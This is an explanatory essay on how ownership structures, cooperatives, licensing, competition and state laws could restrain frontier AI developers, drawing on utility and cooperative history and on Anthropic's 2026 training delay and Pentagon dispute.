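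**Price control.** Suppose a commission applied the rate-of-return formula to Northmere, which owns $100 billion of data centres and chips. Operating costs are $15 billion a year, depreciation is $20 billion because chips age quickly, and taxes are $3 billion. With a permitted return of 10%, its allowed revenue would be $48 billion, including $10 billion of profit.

Northmere could no longer earn a fortune by skipping safety tests and launching early, because the commission would lower its prices. But it could double its permitted profit by doubling its data centres. If the commission also counted training runs as investments, Northmere would have a new reason to race to train larger models. It would earn nothing extra on the salaries of its safety staff. The commission could refuse to pay for wasteful projects, but it would have to know which training runs were wasteful.

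**A licence.** Unlike current state AI laws, which mainly require disclosure, a licence would let a regulator stop a developer before anything went wrong. The most detailed recent proposal comes from Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. In October 2026 she released a framework for a National AI Charter Act, which is not yet a bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes its main terms:

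- An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years.
- High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and get federal approval before release.
- Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.
- Each board would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate.
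- A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both.

Executives would also have to certify every quarter, under penalty of perjury, that their company was complying. This would address false reporting like that seen in the water industry, but only if inspectors could check the certifications.

The framework would change ownership as well as regulation. Alphabet would probably have to separate its models from its data centres, while Anthropic, which rents much of its computing, might have less to give up. The framework doesn't define an AI company, so it is hard to be more precise. It is also unclear how the required board seats would fit with Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation's right to appoint every director.

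Others want a strong regulator without going as far. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) calls for a new expert agency, arguing that the government keeps stretching laws written for other industries. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) recommends utility-style rules on separation, equal access and prices, and publicly provided AI services that would compete with private ones.

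### Speed, territory and capture

Critics say that AI changes too fast for this kind of regulation. A rate case can take a year, and a developer may replace the model in that time. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the industry's basic structure is fairly stable. Applications depend on models, which depend on cloud computing, which depends on chips, and a few companies dominate much of this chain. Their reply is convincing for rules on ownership or on equal treatment of cloud customers, but less so for safety tests, which have to keep up with what each new model can do.

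AI developers also have no natural territory. An electricity company cannot move its wires to another state, and its customers usually cannot buy from a rival abroad. An AI developer can serve customers worldwide over the internet, and several developers compete for the same customers. If an American commission delayed Northmere's model, some customers would switch to a foreign one. Data centres and cloud computing fit the utility model better because the buildings stay where they are. Even so, an article on cloud regulation in Tech Policy Press concedes that nobody has successfully extended public utility law to a new industry in decades.

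Adam Thierer argues in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that officials would end up choosing which companies and technical approaches to support. He mainly opposes public ownership and accepts generally applicable regulation. A charter system, however, could have the same effect. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) calls licensing impractical and anti-competitive, but supports safety standards and a dedicated regulator. Companies that already have a licence and a large legal team may welcome a licensing requirement because it makes entry harder for newcomers.

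That worry is part of the broader problem of capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In 2021 the Ohio utility FirstEnergy admitted paying $4.3 million to a company controlled by a man who was about to become the state's chief utility regulator. Capture can also happen without bribes, when a regulator depends on a company for information or its staff hope to work there. Sitaraman points out that some rules that businesses like, such as those that make electricity reliable, also serve the public, so a company's support for a rule does not prove capture.

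Jayapal's framework offers some protection by funding the new authority from charter fees, so it would not have to ask Congress for money every year. But every large developer would have to win its charter from Congress itself, which would give the industry's richest companies a strong reason to spend on elections. The authority would also need its own expert testers, and most people with those skills work for the developers or could earn far more there.

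## Cooperatives and ownership by users or staff

A cooperative is meant to protect the people who depend on a business by making them its owners, so they choose the board and share any surplus. A consumer cooperative belongs to its customers, a worker cooperative to its staff, and a producer cooperative to independent suppliers, such as dairy farmers who sell their milk through it.

Each member of a cooperative usually has one vote, regardless of how much they buy, earn or invest. But cooperatives often share profits in proportion to how much each member uses them, so a farm that buys $20,000 of electricity a year might get ten times the refund of a household that buys $2,000.

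One member, one vote works badly when members want different things. A proposal that gives 60 members $10 each and costs the other 40 $100 each would pass, even though the group would lose $3,400 overall. Hansmann's theory therefore predicts that member ownership works best when members have similar interests. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) points out that employee-owned firms usually belong to people who do much the same job, such as the senior lawyers in a law firm.

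He also notes that local hardware shops often own the company behind their shared brand, but fast-food restaurants rarely do. A fast-food chain has to be able to expel a restaurant with low standards, but co-owners find it hard to punish one another. An AI cooperative could have the same trouble with a member who misused its model.

### Rural electric cooperatives

In the mid-1930s only about a tenth of American farms had electricity, because private utilities thought rural lines would be unprofitable. In 1936 Congress set aside $410 million for ten years of loans, nearly $10 billion in today's money. Farmers formed cooperatives, borrowed the money and built the lines. Smith (2026) reports in *Empowering the Energy Transition in Rural Electric Cooperatives* that about 90% of farms had electricity by 1950. The cooperatives' trade association, NRECA, says 830 local cooperatives serve 42 million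 people today.

Few of those people vote. ILSR's *Just How Democratic are Rural Electric Cooperatives?* (2016) found that turnout in board elections was below 10% at more than 70% of cooperatives. In 2009 Randy Wilson became the first person in 71 years to challenge a sitting director at Jackson Energy, a Kentucky cooperative. He lost by 740 votes to 151, with less than 2% of members voting. The cooperative had collected hundreds of proxies, which let one member vote for another, and handed them out at the meeting. Interlochen Public Radio (2026) reports that turnout is still as low as 10% at some Michigan cooperatives.

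Members have little reason to pay attention to how their cooperative is run. Someone who spends ten evenings studying the accounts and saves every household $5 gets only $5. In an ordinary company, an investor with a tenth of the shares would get a tenth of the total saving. Jeter, Thomas and Wells (2018) argue in *Democracy and Dysfunction* that one vote per member prevents anyone from building a large enough stake to make supervision worthwhile. As a result, many boards have in effect chosen their own members.

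Some boards have abused this freedom. Choctaw Electric in Oklahoma raised members' bills by as much as $150 a year and gave its chief executive $2.1 million, according to ILSR. At Pedernales Electric in Texas, members and local newspapers exposed theft by the manager. Lawsuits and pressure from legislators helped force out the board.

The cooperatives still do their main job well. They took eight of the top ten places in a 2025 survey of how satisfied residential customers were with their electricity companies. This fits Hansmann's prediction, since nearly all members want cheap, reliable power. But similar interests have not been enough to make members supervise their managers.

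Coal pollution is a better test of restraint because it also harms people who are not members. In 2021 cooperatives got 32% of their power from coal, compared with 22% nationally, according to *Electric Cooperatives* (Loeb, 2026). Smith blames unaccountable boards, while Loeb also points to old debts and decades-long supply contracts. Several cooperatives in Colorado and New Mexico paid millions of dollars to leave their supplier, Tri-State, partly because it relied on coal. Tri-State then planned more wind and solar power. Members can therefore push for cleaner power, though these members also wanted more local control, and renewable power was getting cheaper.

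### Mondragon and the failure of Fagor

Mondragon, a federation in Spain's Basque Country, is the best-known group of worker cooperatives. In 2018, 98 of its 264 firms were cooperatives, and it employed about 82,000 people, many of whom were not members. Its flagship, the household appliance maker Fagor Electrodomésticos, was for decades the world's largest industrial cooperative but went bankrupt in 2013.

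Basterretxea, Cornforth and Heras-Saizarbitoria (2020) interviewed 30 people involved with the worker cooperative Fagor for *Corporate governance as a key aspect in the failure of worker cooperatives*. Many blamed Fagor's failure on bad investments and slow decisions. In 2005 Fagor borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French competitor, with the approval of 82% of members in the general assembly. Fagor's refrigerator business lost €14.5 million in 2004 alone, but managers never asked the assembly to close the plant because hundreds of members worked there and the managers expected to lose the vote.

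In 2006, members rejected a proposal to cut their Christmas bonus by a quarter. The chief executive left, and the whole governing council resigned. Two years later, members voted 1,262 to 1,149 to accept a bonus cut. Turnout at that meeting was 89%, compared with 25% six months earlier, so members did take part when their own pay was at stake.

The 12 elected members of Fagor's council were supposed to supervise the managers, but many lacked the training to question a multinational's plans. Fagor had about 10,500 employees at its peak in 2006 and only about 3,100 working members the following year. Employees of the foreign companies it had bought could not become members, so they had no vote on decisions that could eliminate their jobs.

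Spain's property crash and cheaper Asian competitors also hurt Fagor, and ordinary companies failed in the same slump. The rest of Mondragon had already provided €300 million when it refused Fagor's request for €170 million, according to NCEO's *Mondragon's Fagor Cooperative Declares Bankruptcy*. The group's other cooperatives survived, and its mutual-aid arrangements greatly reduced the harm to Fagor's members. Fagor's collapse is therefore weak evidence against worker ownership in general, but better evidence that staff will put off a decision that threatens their jobs, even when delay puts the whole company at risk.

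### The building societies that became banks

British building societies are mutuals, owned by their savers and borrowers. A 1986 law allowed them to become banks with shareholders, a change called demutualization. Ten of the 15 largest converted or sold themselves to banks between 1989 and 2000, taking about 80% of the industry's assets with them. Members voted for these deals and typically received free shares or cash.

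None of the ten is an independent bank today. The table shows what had happened to them by the end of 2008, based on a list from the BSA, the societies' trade body.

| Building society | End of mutual ownership | Position at the end of 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Abbey National | Became a bank, 1989 | Santander had bought it in 2004 |
| Cheltenham & Gloucester | Sold to Lloyds, 1995 | Part of Lloyds |
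| National & Provincial | Sold to Abbey National, 1996 | Part of Santander |
| Alliance & Leicester | Became a bank, 1997 | Santander had bought it that October |
| Halifax | Became a bank, 1997 | Part of HBOS, which Lloyds had agreed to rescue |
| Woolwich | Became a bank, 1997 | Barclays had bought it in 2000 |
| Bristol & West | Sold to Bank of Ireland, 1997 | Part of Bank of Ireland |
| Northern Rock | Became a bank, 1997 | Nationalized that February |
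| Birmingham Midshires | Sold to Halifax, 1999 | Part of HBOS |
| Bradford & Bingley | Became a bank, 2000 | Mortgages nationalized, savings business sold to Santander |

In *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*, Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell compared the ten converted societies with similar mutuals. In the three years after conversion, the new banks' median return on equity was 26%, compared with 14% for the mutuals. They also set aside more for bad loans. The share of their funding that came from ordinary savers fell from about 75% to 69%, and more of the rest came from financial markets, where lending dried up in 2007.

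The comparison suggests that shareholder ownership encouraged risk, but the law also contributed to the difference. Building societies, unlike the banks, had to raise at least half their funds from members and put at least three-quarters of their assets into loans secured on homes. Mutual ownership did not guarantee safety, since the Dunfermline Building Society failed in 2009 after losses on commercial property.

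The conversions also show how a cooperative can lose its mission through a democratic vote. If an AI cooperative with 100 million members became worth $1 trillion, a sale could bring each member $10,000. From 1997 many building societies guarded against this temptation by requiring new members to sign over any future windfall to charity, and no society has demutualized since 2000. The charity rule was not the only reason, because most of the remaining societies were also too small to survive as independent banks.

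### Visa and SWIFT

Companies can also be members of a cooperative. Bank of America created the credit-card network that became Visa and licensed other banks to use it. The licensees worried that Bank of America could exploit them, so the bank sold them the network. Competing banks could then share it without any one of them controlling it. Its owners grew from hundreds of banks to thousands before Visa sold shares to the public in 2008.

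The member banks looked after their own interests, sometimes in ways that harmed others. Visa barred them from issuing American Express cards until American courts struck down the rule. Retailers had to pay the network's fees but had no vote. In 2003 Visa and Mastercard, which banks also owned, agreed to pay about $3 billion to settle a lawsuit by retailers.

SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks, is still a cooperative. A group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in Belgium in 1973. Members hold shares in proportion to their use of the network, so large users have more say than they would under one member, one vote. The six countries whose members hold the most shares can each propose two of the 25 directors.

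Co-owners can discipline one another when one member's carelessness threatens the rest, as SWIFT's did after a theft in 2016. Thieves used the account of Bangladesh's central bank to send false SWIFT messages and stole $81 million. SWIFT then introduced compulsory security rules for all users and began reporting to financial regulators those that failed to confirm their compliance. SWIFT has been much less willing to cut off banks for political reasons. It disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 and Russian banks in 2022 because European law required it.

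### Are worker-owned firms more productive or safer?

High failure rates do not explain why worker cooperatives are rare. *The Relative Survival of Worker Cooperatives and Barriers to Their Creation* (2013) reviewed studies from several countries and found that cooperatives failed less often than conventional firms. In Uruguay, worker-run firms were about 29% less likely to close at any given time than comparable conventional firms.

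The evidence on productivity is also favourable. *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2009) found that French cooperatives were at least as productive as conventional firms, and that conventional firms in some industries could have produced more with the same staff and equipment by organizing work as the cooperatives did. Selection may explain part of this, because workers probably form cooperatives where they expect them to succeed.

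Members of worker cooperatives seem to accept lower or less certain pay in return for safer jobs. John Pencavel, Luigi Pistaferri and Fabiano Schivardi found that wages in Italian cooperatives were 14% lower than in conventional firms and varied more, while employment varied less. A preference for safe jobs could make an AI developer's staff wary of a gamble that might bankrupt the company, but it gives them much less reason to worry about a release that is safe for the company and dangerous to others.

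### Cooperative and public AI projects

The most developed idea for cooperative AI is the data cooperative. *Data Cooperatives* (2025) defines it as an organization whose members contribute their data, jointly control its use and share the benefits. A cooperative of patients, for example, could license its members' medical records to a developer on condition that nobody used the resulting model to set insurance prices. The condition would give the cooperative some control over that use, but a developer that disliked it could often find other data. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that data cooperatives also lack the computers to use the data they hold.

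Switzerland has built an AI model, Apertus, with public money. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released it in September 2025, and an improved version followed in July 2026 (CSCS, 2026). The team published the weights, the training methods and details of the training data. Apertus is not a cooperative, since its users don't elect anyone to run it. They can use it without permission, and because the weights are public, its makers cannot recall a copy that somebody is misusing.

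Organizations can share computing capacity by lending machines or by paying for them together. Public AI, which offers access to open models, ran Apertus on 20 computing clusters lent by partners in at least five countries. The partners, which included Amazon's cloud business, kept ownership of the machines. Public AI allotted 115,000 hours of chip time in the first month, according to its *With love, from Switzerland*. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, is closer to a cooperative. The European Union and 11 countries paid for it, and the countries divide their half of the computing time according to what each contributed.

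A compute cooperative could have real power over safety by refusing to run dangerous training jobs, but only if its members owned enough chips that a refusal would hinder the developer.

### Could members pay for a frontier model?

The table compares these budgets with Anthropic's contract to rent computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. It uses an assumed price of $2.50 for an hour on an advanced AI chip. Anthropic can also use the rented computers to serve customers, so the contract is a measure of scale rather than the price of one training run.

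| Project | Approximate value | How long it would pay for the SpaceX contract |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI's first month of running Apertus | $290,000 | 10 minutes |
| Swiss AI Initiative's first 10 million chip hours | $25 million | 15 hours |
| LUMI | Over $200 million | Less than a week |
| Rural electrification loans of 1936, in today's money | Nearly $10 billion | 8 months |
| American electric cooperatives' ten-year plans for power plants and lines | $88 billion | Nearly 6 years |

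The Swiss AI Initiative also has 20 million Swiss francs from the country's federal universities and research institutes, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. That would pay for roughly another 15 hours. In 2024 Dario Amodei said that some models then in training cost about $1 billion, and that he expected later ones to cost $10 billion or more. A public project can train a useful model for far less, but it cannot compete at the frontier on the Swiss budget.

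Electric cooperatives can borrow on a large scale because their power lines last for decades and their customers can rarely switch supplier. An AI model may be out of date within a year, and its users can quickly switch to another. Lenders might accept data centres as security, but an AI cooperative would struggle to borrow $10 billion for a training run that could fail.

If a hundred million users each paid $100 to join a cooperative, it would raise $10 billion. Users could afford this, since it equals five months of a $20 monthly subscription. It would be hard to get them to pay before there is a model to use, and then to pay again for the next one. Large companies could do this more easily. A hundred banks and hospital groups could contribute $100 million each and run an AI developer together, as banks once ran Visa.

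The American government started the electric cooperatives with low-interest loans, and it could do the same for AI cooperatives. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five very large AI computing centres. State money is the most plausible way to cover the difference between what members can raise and what a frontier AI company needs. But a government that supplied most of the money would expect a say in how the company is run, and members might have little more than a vote on minor matters.

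### Whose interests would members represent?

Suppose Northmere, the hypothetical developer whose new model could help people attack power grids, were a cooperative of 10 million users. Releasing the model would save them $4 billion, or $400 each. The expected damage from attacks is $20 billion, spread evenly over 340 million Americans, or about $59 each. Each member would have a net gain of about $341, so they would vote for the release even though the country would lose $16 billion overall.

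If 5,000 employees owned Northmere instead, each would gain $800,000 and have an even stronger reason to vote yes. OpenAI's staff had a lucrative share sale at stake when they helped reverse Sam Altman's dismissal, and Anthropic's employees hold votes that might one day help its founders overrule its trust. But if every American were a member, each would gain about $12 and lose $59, so they would vote to wait. How broad the membership is therefore matters more than whether the company is a cooperative, though even a vote of all Americans would leave out harm to people abroad.

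Supporters of worker ownership can answer that employees are more than investors. They see problems before outsiders do, and some have acted against their own financial interests. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and Google decided not to renew it. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publicly asked for stronger protection for people who warn about AI risks. These are good reasons to give staff a voice, but weaker evidence of how a majority would vote, because employees who speak out may care more about safety than most of their colleagues.

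A cooperative could also reserve board seats for people outside the company. Eroski, Mondragon's supermarket chain, divides its governing council equally between workers and consumers, so different groups can share control. But Hansmann finds that large firms almost never have such mixed ownership, which suggests that disagreements between the groups harm the firm. The people an AI model might harm are also much harder to identify than shoppers. The future victims of a cyberattack could not elect representatives, for example, so somebody else would have to appoint them.

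Low turnout is easier to fix. The electric cooperative on the Hawaiian island of Kauai lets members vote by phone, online or by post, publishes a guide to the candidates and has an outside agency count the ballots. Its average turnout was 31%, among the highest in the country. Small, remote cooperatives tend to have higher turnout anyway, so an AI cooperative with millions of scattered users might not do as well.

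### The five questions

1. Who chooses the directors? The members do, usually with one vote each. When few of them vote, existing directors and managers may decide the result. Governments and universities choose the leaders of public projects such as Apertus.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? The board can, and in some cooperatives the members' assembly can too. Nobody can recall a model like Apertus once people have downloaded it.

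3. Who can change the rules? The members, who may vote to sell the business if the price is high enough. A rule that sends their gains to charity takes away most of the temptation.

4. Who can enforce the rules in court? Members can generally sue directors who break their duties. Members of American electric cooperatives, like anyone else, can also complain to the tax authorities if the board breaks the conditions of the cooperative's tax exemption. Outsiders generally cannot sue the directors merely because the cooperative's decisions affect them.

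5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? Fagor's members received more accounts and plans than many of them could understand. An AI cooperative could appoint independent experts to its board, as about half of 60 large cooperatives in one survey had done. It would have to pay them from members' money, and members who wanted a quick release might not want to hear their advice.

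## Rivals, financiers and governments: what can defeat an owner who wants restraint

A cooperative's members may vote for a dangerous release because it saves them money. But a developer may also fail to hold back when its owner sincerely wants it to. The argument that ownership can restrain a developer needs four premises to be true:

1. The overseer, such as a trust or a charity's board, wants restraint.
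2. The overseer learns of the danger in time.
3. The overseer can afford to act.
4. Acting changes the outcome.

The first two depend mostly on who the overseers are and what the company must tell them. The other two depend heavily on people outside the company. Rivals can launch what the company holds back, financiers can stop funding it, and governments can punish it.

### Why a rival can make restraint pointless

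Suppose Northmere, the hypothetical developer with the dangerous model, has one rival, Calder, whose similar model is almost ready. Each can launch now or wait until its model is safe.

| | Northmere's profit | Calder's profit | Expected damage to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | $6 billion | $6 billion | None |
| Only Northmere launches | $10 billion | $1 billion | $20 billion |
| Only Calder launches | $1 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion |
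| Both launch | $4 billion | $4 billion | $22 billion |

Northmere earns $4 billion more by launching than by waiting if Calder waits, and $3 billion more if Calder launches. A board that cares only about profit will therefore launch whatever Calder does. If Calder's board thinks the same way, both companies launch and each earns $4 billion, instead of the $6 billion each would have earned if both had waited.

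Suppose a trust controls Northmere and cares as much about a dollar of public damage as about a dollar of profit. If Calder waits, the trust should wait too, because it gives up $4 billion to prevent $20 billion of damage. If Calder launches, waiting costs Northmere $3 billion and prevents only $2 billion of damage. Even this trust should launch unless it has good reason to think Calder will wait.

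The result depends on how similar the two models are. If Northmere is well ahead, holding its model back prevents most of the damage until Calder catches up. Anthropic was in roughly this position in April 2026, when it gave its Mythos model only to selected organizations so they could secure their software. The model had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks on them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimated that its ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of trend. Rivals probably could not have offered an equivalent at once, so the restriction gave defenders some time before Anthropic released a similar model with safeguards in June.

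Such leads are rare and short. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole industry.

The companies' promises show the same pressure. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have very different owners, but the Future of Life Institute reports that all four have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. In *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026), Sabina Nong, who led the institute's research, explains that an earlier policy committed Anthropic to pause on its own once its models passed certain thresholds. The current policy commits it only to consider a pause if competitors do the same.

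In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) thinks one company's restraint can still influence the others, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in it. But companies can also copy a retreat. One of the institute's reviewers wrote that Anthropic's weaker pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

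### Anthropic delays a training run

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed work on its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and lasts at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes the announcement in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

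Amodei attributes the decision only to "we" and does not mention Anthropic's board or its trust in the announcement. The managers therefore seem to have chosen restraint themselves, with no sign that an overseer had to impose it. Anthropic's ownership may still have helped, because outside shareholders could not have voted the managers out, though they do not seem to have wanted to. The shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report that Parekh cites, but Amodei announced several other measures in the same essay.

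The delay probably did little to slow AI progress. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic put off one training run while its research continued. The table compares this estimate with the group's estimates for stricter measures, including a cap on computing proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026).

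| Measure | Status | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Anthropic is doing it | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | Anthropic is trying it | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Amodei wants a law requiring it | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 months later |
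| Limit research on more capable models to 15% of computing | Proposed for AI companies generally | Rapid AI-driven progress starts about a year later |

These are forecasts from one group's model of a process that nobody has observed, so the comparison between them is more useful than the exact figures. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model and also finds that waiting periods have modest effects. The paper explains that researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might buy "an extra year or two".

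The estimate of two to three days also leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is security work. If those six weeks of work stopped somebody from stealing Anthropic's weights, that could matter far more than a few days' difference in when a new capability arrives.

### What would a long pause cost?

Anthropic can easily afford six weeks. Its final prospectus shows roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing. Zinner reports that these extend over many years, with only $70.7 billion due in the first. Mowshowitz put the company's cash at $131 billion before its share sale, which brought in about $117 billion more after costs. Together, these sums would cover the first year's commitments about three and a half times.

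A long pause would be much harder to afford. After spending all $248 billion of that cash, Anthropic would still need about $652 billion from customers or new financing. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. If a pause froze revenue at that level, raising $652 billion from customers would take nearly ten years, even if Anthropic spent none of the revenue on salaries. Revenue might well fall, because customers could move to rivals with newer models. Anthropic could perhaps rent out some of its unused computers, but the customers would probably be the competitors it was worried about.

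The company has therefore signed contracts that it can pay for only if it keeps growing quickly. The trust can elect directors who want a two-year pause, but those directors would inherit the contracts.

Suppliers such as Google and the chipmaker AMD hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, but their contracts still give them some influence over whether it pauses. These contracts cover when Anthropic can draw on financing, which delivery milestones release money, and what happens if it fails to pay rent. For example, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic receives and installs AMD's chips, and half of that is still to come. If Anthropic paused and took fewer chips, it might not get the rest. Zinner notes that these rights do not show that any supplier has pressured Anthropic.

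Investors also bought shares on the understanding that Anthropic would move fast. As Mowshowitz reads the October filing, Anthropic told them that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to automate AI research, and that it would not slow down alone. A month later it did slow down alone, but only for a few weeks.

### The Pentagon and Claude

Anthropic's longest fight over restraint has been with a customer, the American military. Its contracts let the military use Claude, but not for "lethal autonomous warfare" or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. He met Amodei on February 24 and gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused on February 26.

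On March 3 Hegseth designated Claude a supply-chain risk under a 2018 procurement law, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. This account comes from the appeals court's opinion, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Courts have disagreed about whether the government's blacklisting of Anthropic was legal. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation, which was made under a different law. According to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that a model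 with too many restrictions might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. It still appears not to have decided on Anthropic's request.

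Anthropic could afford to refuse. It says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but it still completed a very large share sale in November. A smaller company that depended on government contracts might have had to give in, no matter who owned it.

It is much less clear that the refusal changed what the military does with AI. Other developers want the work, and xAI has committed to military uses "without ideological constraints", the Future of Life Institute reports. Anthropic also could see only part of what happened under its own contracts. After news reports linked Claude to an American strike on a school in Iran that reportedly killed about 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used Claude. He added that the use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, because a person had made the final decision.

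An elected government, rather than a company or its trustees, should arguably decide how its armed forces use a tool. But the government has also imposed more restraint than Anthropic chose. In June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend Fable 5, the safeguarded successor to Mythos, on national security grounds within days of its release. The trust's power to choose directors could not have prevented either order.

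### Do developers with unusual owners behave better?

The best available comparison of developers' conduct is the same index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026, using 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Most of the evidence was public, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew about. The institute averaged their grades within each area, then across areas, to get an overall grade.

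| Company | Who controls it | Overall grade | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust elects most of the board | C+ | B |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit appoints the board | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose founders hold about half the votes | C | C- |
| Meta | Its founder | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | Investors, in China | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Alibaba, a listed Chinese company | D- | D- |
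| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Private owners, in China | F | F |
| Mistral | Private investors, in France | F | F |

The two companies with a trust or nonprofit in charge came first and second. If ownership were unrelated to the grades, this would happen by chance one time in 36, or one time in ten if only the five American-owned companies are compared.

This result is partly built into the index, because one of its governance indicators is whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. A rough check is to average the letter grades in the other five areas, with an A worth 4 points and a C worth 2. Anthropic then gets 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0. The order stays the same, but OpenAI is barely ahead of Google DeepMind, which is a division of an ordinary corporation.

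A harder problem is that the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI already worried about AI, which may explain both the companies' structures and their conduct. They might have tested their models just as carefully in an ordinary company. The top three are also American, rich and experienced. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan he would not speculate about which of these explained their lead. Grades have also changed while the same person stayed in control. Since the previous index, Mark Zuckerberg's Meta has risen from a D to a D+, and Elon Musk's xAI has fallen from a D to an F.

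Researchers could study the effect of ownership on American hospitals because hundreds of them changed owners while similar ones did not. With only nine AI developers to compare, nobody can find one that closely matches Anthropic except for having no trust. The index also gives companies credit for what they disclose, and the institute could not check most of those disclosures. Even the top companies did badly on controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities, the area closest to the worst dangers, where Anthropic and OpenAI each got a D+.

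### What state laws require of every owner

Three American states have laws that apply to large frontier developers, whoever owns them. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the first two laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the third.

- California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.
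- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million.
- Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits, beginning in 2028.

None of these laws requires a developer to get approval before a release, so its board still decides how much risk to take. But California's law requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A cautious board can therefore make a promise legally binding by putting it in that framework. A later board can weaken the promise by publishing the change and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped the retreat from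 pledges to pause.

The fines are also tiny for these companies. Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The reporting rules may matter more, because they help overseers learn of a danger in time. A trustee who suspects managers of hiding test results could compare their account with an auditor's, and an employee who warned the authorities would have legal protection.

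A law can bind rivals, which no owner can do. If a law made both Northmere and Calder wait, each would earn $6 billion instead of $4 billion, and the public would avoid $22 billion of damage. The three state laws do not require such a wait, and American laws have little power over developers in China that sell elsewhere.

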